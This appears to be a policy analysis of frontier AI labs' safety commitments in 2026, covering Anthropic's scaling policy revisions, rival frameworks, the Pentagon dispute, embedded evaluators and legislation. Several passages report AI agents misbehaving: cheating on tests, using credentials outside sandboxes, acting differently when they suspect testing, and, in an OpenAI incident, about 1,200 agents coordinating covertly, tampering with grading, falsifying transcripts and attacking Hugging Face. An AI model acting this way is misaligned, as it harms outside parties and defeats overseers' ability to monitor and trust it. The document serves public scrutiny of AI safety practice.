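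The industry recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are mostly that developers should make a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it hopes to spread them through example, research and lobbying.

Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. It has met some early. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run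 since April. Anthropic kept this promise, but it also chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

The risk reports are the bigger addition. In them, Anthropic has to estimate the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If it concludes that the industry's models are very dangerous but that its own add little to the danger, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects members of the board.

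Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The current version, 3.4, which took effect on July 8, requires Anthropic to show the full report to at least 200 employees. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to show it to everyone with ordinary clearance.

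### What the appendix on competitors requires

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations that depend on its rivals. Two of these promises apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's pace of improvement has doubled, probably because AI is doing much of the research. The appendix contains no firm promise for the situations in the last two rows of the table.

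| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
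| One is close behind with weak safeguards | No delay |
| Too little to tell | To use its best judgement |

The fourth row describes the case that worries people most, in which a careful lab has a careless rival close behind. In this case, Anthropic has promised only its existing protections and its company plans. One careless rival would also cancel the promise in the second row. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 41% (0.8⁴).

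The first promise is the strongest, because it would oblige Anthropic to use its lead for safety. It resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the size of a lab's lead limits how cautious it can be without losing the race. But Anthropic would need clear evidence about what its competitors are about to build, and labs keep their internal models secret. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

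In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so. On November 30 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore weaken a written promise to pause and still pause later. But its rivals can't rely on restraint that depends on what its managers decide at the time.

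### A broken promise or an honest correction

Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly with the familiar argument that a developer that pauses alone lets careless rivals set the pace. It also said its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but stronger models were available before the trial ended. The evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or a federal government more interested in competitiveness.

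Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, and judges that no company can currently meet it without help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

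The old promise arguably also discouraged honesty. Reaching a danger threshold would have triggered very expensive work or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit reaching one. In early February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which omitted that threshold. A critic can say that Anthropic removed a promise just as it was about to apply. The company can reply that it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which was much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

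Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company let them think its commitment to pause was binding. Williams and Freund themselves don't accuse it of releasing a model that the old rules forbade. They say the company could keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the footnote to carry on, or openly withdraw it and offer something else. They prefer the last option, and on balance think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company won't follow. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections.

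This is a good defence of how Anthropic withdrew the promise, but a weaker one of the need to withdraw it, because the company wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while reckless ones moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". The new policy also leaves a temptation to play down danger, since Anthropic may still justify going ahead by saying that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. It is an improvement, though, that Anthropic now has to make that argument in public.

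The rewrite also changed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. With perfect information, the two policies might often produce the same result, but when nobody knows what competitors are doing, the new policy favours carrying on where the old one favoured caution.

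Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was at the time. Amodei's later calls for binding rules and for pacing partly answer that criticism.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

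Anthropic reached the most important threshold in the new policy within nine months. On November 10, 2026, it told prospective investors that AI-assisted research had met its test for a doubling in the pace of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain.

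Under the old policy, such a dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to pause unless it had a higher level of safeguards, which it never fully defined. The new policy requires it to carry out its own plans. These include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, trying unusual ways of protecting its systems, and testing Claude systematically for hidden bad behaviour. They do not include stopping. The appendix could still require a delay, but only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong argument for safety and had better safeguards than Anthropic's.

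In July Anthropic also changed the definition of the threshold, specifying that it would not be crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was merely steady or slowing. It wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it found hard to define. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's position as of July 15, a week after the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low then, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, below the 2 that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean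 towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

It is encouraging that an outside organisation saw private data and published a disagreement, but the public can check much less than that organisation could. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it removed nothing from it.

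These reviews test only Anthropic's reasoning about danger. The company promises a separate outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures.

### Exceptions in rivals' policies

As Brundage noted, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar exceptions for careless rivals, but the conditions differ a good deal. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

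Google DeepMind gave itself more flexibility in the Frontier Safety Framework it published in February 2025. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic reorganised its policy in much the same way a year later.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model reaches the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios. A model that helped attackers no more than a rival's existing product might therefore not count. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, relied on fixed limits in its framework of August 2025, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted requests about weapons. These limits don't loosen when a competitor becomes careless, but the company can still change them.

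Whether such exceptions could start a race to the bottom depends on their terms. If every lab had OpenAI's exception, a race could start only if at least one lab ignored the rules, because the exception doesn't let a lab be the first to lower its safeguards or go below the most careless competitor. Under Google DeepMind's wording, two labs could each decline to adopt an expensive safeguard because the other had not adopted it, without either breaking its commitment.

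### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also made eight joint commitments at the White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release, protecting their model weights and reporting publicly on what their systems can do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may be protecting their weights without disclosing how, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. But rivals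 have little reason to take risks in return for a promise they can't check.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and four more joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the agreement, but some companies failed to do it. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still had none. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

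The existing frameworks are thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would score 52%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote, not how they behave. Even so, the 52% figure suggests that companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another, which is how Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work.

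Anthropic's version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks a company can't control. Anthropic signed that promise without any condition about competitors. The White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call two months later rely on similar public pledges.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The clearest broken promises concern timing. A company under pressure to release a model rarely announces that it will skip safety tests, but it can give testers less time or publish the results late.

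In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023, said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of tests that computers can run, but it is less convincing for dangers that people discover by spending a long time with a model.

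Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but the public could already use the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document in August. Customers and officials can't use a safety report to judge whether a company should release a model if the report comes out after the release. The delays were short and caused no disaster. But publishing a report on time is much easier than pausing research for months, so these lapses are a bad sign for harder promises.

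### The Pentagon as a customer

A government can press a company harder than an ordinary customer can, because it can also punish the company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. Early the next year, they clashed over how the military could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

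Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions. On February 27, 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. At a later hearing, the company's lawyer said the government normally reserves the designation for firms from countries it considers adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer argued that a department unhappy with Claude could simply have stopped buying it.

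The department issued two designations under different laws. In a court brief, Anthropic (2026) explains that it therefore had to challenge them separately, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Blocks the first designation for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second |
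| August | District court, San Francisco | Finds the first designation unlawful |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second by two votes to one |

The San Francisco rulings did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further challenge. The second designation was enough to keep Claude out of defence work.

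Keeping its promise cost Anthropic money, though probably less than it had reason to fear. The department's whole $200 million, even if paid in one year, would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The greater danger was that other customers would leave. Hegseth had at first announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. In court the government took a much narrower position on the first designation, accepting that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In April the Washington judges described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In October, Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1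 risk factors include human extinction*.

These two exceptions survived heavier pressure than the promise to pause faced, but they were in some ways easier to keep. Anyone can understand a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and staff would probably notice if the company dropped it, whereas the promise to pause depended on ambiguous tests of future models. Refusing the Pentagon also lost Anthropic a customer without slowing its research. A lab that believes it must stay at the frontier to do any good can accept losing revenue more easily than delaying its research.

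Other labs took the work. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" terms a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of Trump's order. The contract allowed all lawful purposes, but Altman said it also reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. After heavy criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against the surveillance of Americans. Because the military could replace Claude, Anthropic's refusal alone could not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. But the public argument about that refusal seems to have led to somewhat better protection for Americans in a competitor's contract.

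## What individual companies' choices have changed so far

Most claims about a single lab's influence concern how safe it can make its own models and whether its rivals then do the same. These claimed effects are much bigger than a few improved sentences in OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

### Labs under the same pressure

AI labs with the same customers, investors and rivals perform differently on safety, so competition alone doesn't settle how careful a company can be. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. On a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

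The same three companies led the previous edition, as Fortune (2025) reported. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Both are well-funded American companies competing in the same market, so the race alone doesn't explain why one rose while the other fell.

These grades measure how companies organise and describe their safety work more than how their models behave. A company can raise its grade by publishing more, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a safety framework that explains in more detail how the company identifies risks. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outsiders. The panel only considered evidence up to June 3, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even companies well ahead of the others may be unsafe, since none got more than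 a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

Running the same test on several labs' models measures behaviour more directly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and looked for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic program for running models as agents. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the instructions in such a program can also affect how much a model cheats.

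OpenAI's models don't always do worse than Anthropic's. When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned than a Claude model of the time, according to VentureBeat. A lab's record can evidently change from one model to the next, as one would expect if training decisions matter.

### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's models became much more likely to respect the limits of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, within five months in which competition didn't ease. The company tests this after deliberately weakening the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

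However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safe in testing but be unsafe in real use. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5 (39% of the time), it would need to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to bring the overall rate down to 3.1%. The UK AI Security Institute found a comparably high figure in a separate test of a pre-release version, where the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

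The models' suspicion that they were being tested could account for the entire improvement, but it probably doesn't. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 also reached 3.3% on the sandbox test, and it was presumably among the models that voiced suspicion less often. Anthropic seems to have made a real improvement, but nobody yet knows how much of it would hold outside a test.

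### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known accident of 2026 also began in a test. In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which each agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others running an unreleased model that the company described as highly persistent.

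Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

The trouble started because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included tasks whose weaknesses can't be used to break in. Agents given those tasks could succeed only by cheating. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software through one package repository, Artifactory, which isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. On July 8 an agent began to leave messages there by creating directories in the repository's cache. More than 50 agents joined within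 a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could have produced the right one for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to go through their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

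One agent did much of the coordinating and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target software with a version they could break into, while others tried to alter their own transcripts or tamper with the grading. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. On July 11, this work led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked, rather than for answers. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but the investigators don't know why so many ended then.

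Several of OpenAI's decisions made this possible. The company ran a huge number of agents at once, included a model it knew to be unusually persistent, and connected them all to a repository that let them find one another. It went ahead with GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks after METR reported the model's record cheating rate. People had time to notice the message board, which had been running for more than two days when the attack began. Competition did not make any of these decisions unavoidable, though a company in less of a hurry might have checked the tasks and the repository first.

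According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think tighter security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Transcripts are among a company's main records of what its agents did, but the agents also learned to make theirs show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found falsification of this kind, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

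Like OpenAI, Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had breached other organisations' systems, and in August Meta became the third major lab to do so. Nolan (2026), citing The Information, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model gained internet access during a security test because an outside testing firm had set the test up wrongly, then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Earlier in the year, METR had concluded that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could all start small unauthorised operations inside the companies that built them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

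Labs with quite different cultures made similar mistakes, which supports the view that the general state of the technology limits how safe any one lab can be. But Amodei describes the other incidents as less severe, and it matters a good deal whether one agent gets out or 700 do. He also gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down, so OpenAI's accident may have changed its competitors' plans more than any of its deliberate choices did.

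### Safety frameworks after 2023

Whether careful practices also spread is harder to establish. Safety frameworks are the oldest case. After Anthropic's policy of September 2023, these labs followed:

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The British government had asked labs for safety policies that autumn |
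| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul summit took place the following week |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | The Seoul pledge fell due that month |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | 17 and 23 | The same deadline |

The last column weakens the case for imitation. Three of the four followers published just before an international summit, when governments and journalists would be asking what they had done. OpenAI is the lab most likely to have followed Anthropic's example, but its policy came only three months after Anthropic's, which is quick for a policy of that kind, and it had announced in October 2023 that it was already working on one. Anthropic also didn't invent the idea alone. ARC Evals, which became METR, was promoting responsible scaling policies at the time and advised Anthropic on its policy.

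Anthropic could still have had an indirect influence. When governments asked for frameworks in Seoul, they could point to three that already existed, and it is easier to demand that a company do something its competitors already do. Anthropic probably led a few labs to adopt frameworks some months earlier than they otherwise would have, but some frameworks would probably exist today even without it.

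The copies were looser than the original in some respects, with weaker conditions for holding a model back, and later the original became looser too. According to a Future of Life Institute report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous by summer 2026, and some cited their competitors. At least one of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to mean that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

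Companies adopted the practice of writing a framework, but also that of making its hardest promise depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry a year before Anthropic did. If similarity and timing count as evidence that Anthropic influenced Google to adopt a framework in 2024, they should also count as evidence that Google helped influence Anthropic to weaken its commitments in 2026.

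### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than publishing a framework, so Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of what rivals will copy. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model's hacking ability was too great a leap for an ordinary release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar.

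Some people suspected that Mythos's cyber capabilities were overhyped. Epoch AI (June 2026), a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. The public waited about two months for a model of this class. On June 9 Anthropic launched one, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that blocked some of its abilities by passing some requests to a weaker model.

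OpenAI took a partly similar step within a week or so of Anthropic's announcement. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer requests about security, to defenders whose identity it had checked. But OpenAI had started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic kept its model from the public, whereas OpenAI gave approved users a less restricted version of a model that was already public.

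This looks more like two companies reaching the same idea than one following the other. Both had been measuring their models' hacking skills for years, and both had frameworks that called for stronger safeguards as those skills grew. Anthropic's announcement may have affected when and how widely OpenAI released its new model, but OpenAI would probably have done something for defenders anyway.

Google responded mostly by agreeing on May 5, along with Microsoft and xAI, to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The timing suggests that Mythos Preview had alarmed people, including officials. But a company that lets officials test a model has not promised to delay its release,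 and the government had its own reasons for wanting access.

Anthropic's restraint changed its own release and gave some defenders a head start, but it probably had little effect on what rivals did with their models. That is roughly what the sceptics would expect of a step that costs money. However, two months is a short time to judge whether an example influences rivals, and any rival without a comparable model had nothing to hold back.

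### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The quickest response to Anthropic came on September 12, 2026, when Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators and Altman matched the commitment the same day. Within a week, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis, who had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the month before, had also spoken in favour of the idea. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations welcomed these statements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) and set out conditions for a credible programme. For example, evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

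Anthropic began after about a month and OpenAI after about two.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public start | October 15 | November 16 |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce |
| Kind of access | Employee-like access for a METR team | Access that depends on each project |
| Can the company remove confidential material from reports? | Yes | Yes |

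Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. The access largely fulfilled the promise within five weeks. Accenture is an odder choice, because the consulting firm also helps businesses adopt Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition about other business.

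OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether OpenAI would notice if models tried to do so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

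OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders ask these useful questions, but they have less access than employees, who can talk to colleagues and read the company's messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff can have substantive conversations only with approved employees unless they involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

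Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This right is valuable because readers will at least know when something is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the programme but also say plainly that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He adds that Goodfire's part, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand and debug their models, looks a lot like contract work.

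OpenAI may have partly followed Anthropic's example, as the theory of the race to the top predicts, but there are other possible explanations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR had already run in February and March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI has supported outside tests before release since GPT-4, and in May it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It also badly needed to reassure people after July, and it had invited Wijk and colleagues in well before Amodei's announcement.

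The signatories of the White House accord then promised to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of honouring the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Government pressure may therefore explain the programme better than Anthropic's example does. But Anthropic's example best explains the wording and timing of Altman's pledge, since he made it within hours and in nearly the same terms. That pledge was the only promise of employee-like access that critics could hold OpenAI to.

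METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation of self-improving AI, according to NPR. Evaluators can influence legislators this way even if Anthropic's rivals never copy the arrangement.

### From company practice to law

Some company practices have since become law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published its first safety framework, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a safety report no later than the release of a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

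Anthropic can claim some of the credit for SB 53. It endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Amodei notes that the company had long argued for compulsory risk assessments. Labs had also already published safety frameworks, which made it hard for them to argue that writing one was impossible. But California would probably have passed something like SB 53 without Anthropic, perhaps later or in a different form. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would also have required written safety plans. Newsom vetoed it, but a group of experts he then appointed recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, both bills' main author, was plainly going to try again.

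The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done. Those three signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

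The code requires more outside testing than most companies had done. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include a model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). European officials had asked for this scrutiny more than a year before Amodei and Altman made their pledges, though they had not asked for evaluators to work inside the company.

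Law in turn changed what companies did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta did so even though it had rejected the European code, so part of its rise in the index may be due to legislators. That makes the rise weaker evidence of what a company can achieve by choice. Mistral signed the code but came last in the index, and in July 2026 the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models, so a company further from the frontier can sign the code and have little to do.

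SB 53 copied the form of company policies, including their main weakness. Each developer still decides which dangers would trigger which safeguards, and it may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

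## How much time a company can give up and what it buys

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, but on November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He considers this delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over the next American lab, and 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over China. The share of its lead that a lab gives up by waiting therefore depends on how long the lead is. The benefit depends on how much later dangerous capabilities arrive and on what people do with the extra time.

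### How far ahead the leaders are

Researchers usually measure a lead by giving the same tests to models from both sides and finding how much earlier a leading model reached the trailing model's score. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

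That is close to the eight-month gap that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI tested the model on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and it did worse than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. A few months later, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that it still lagged behind the American frontier.

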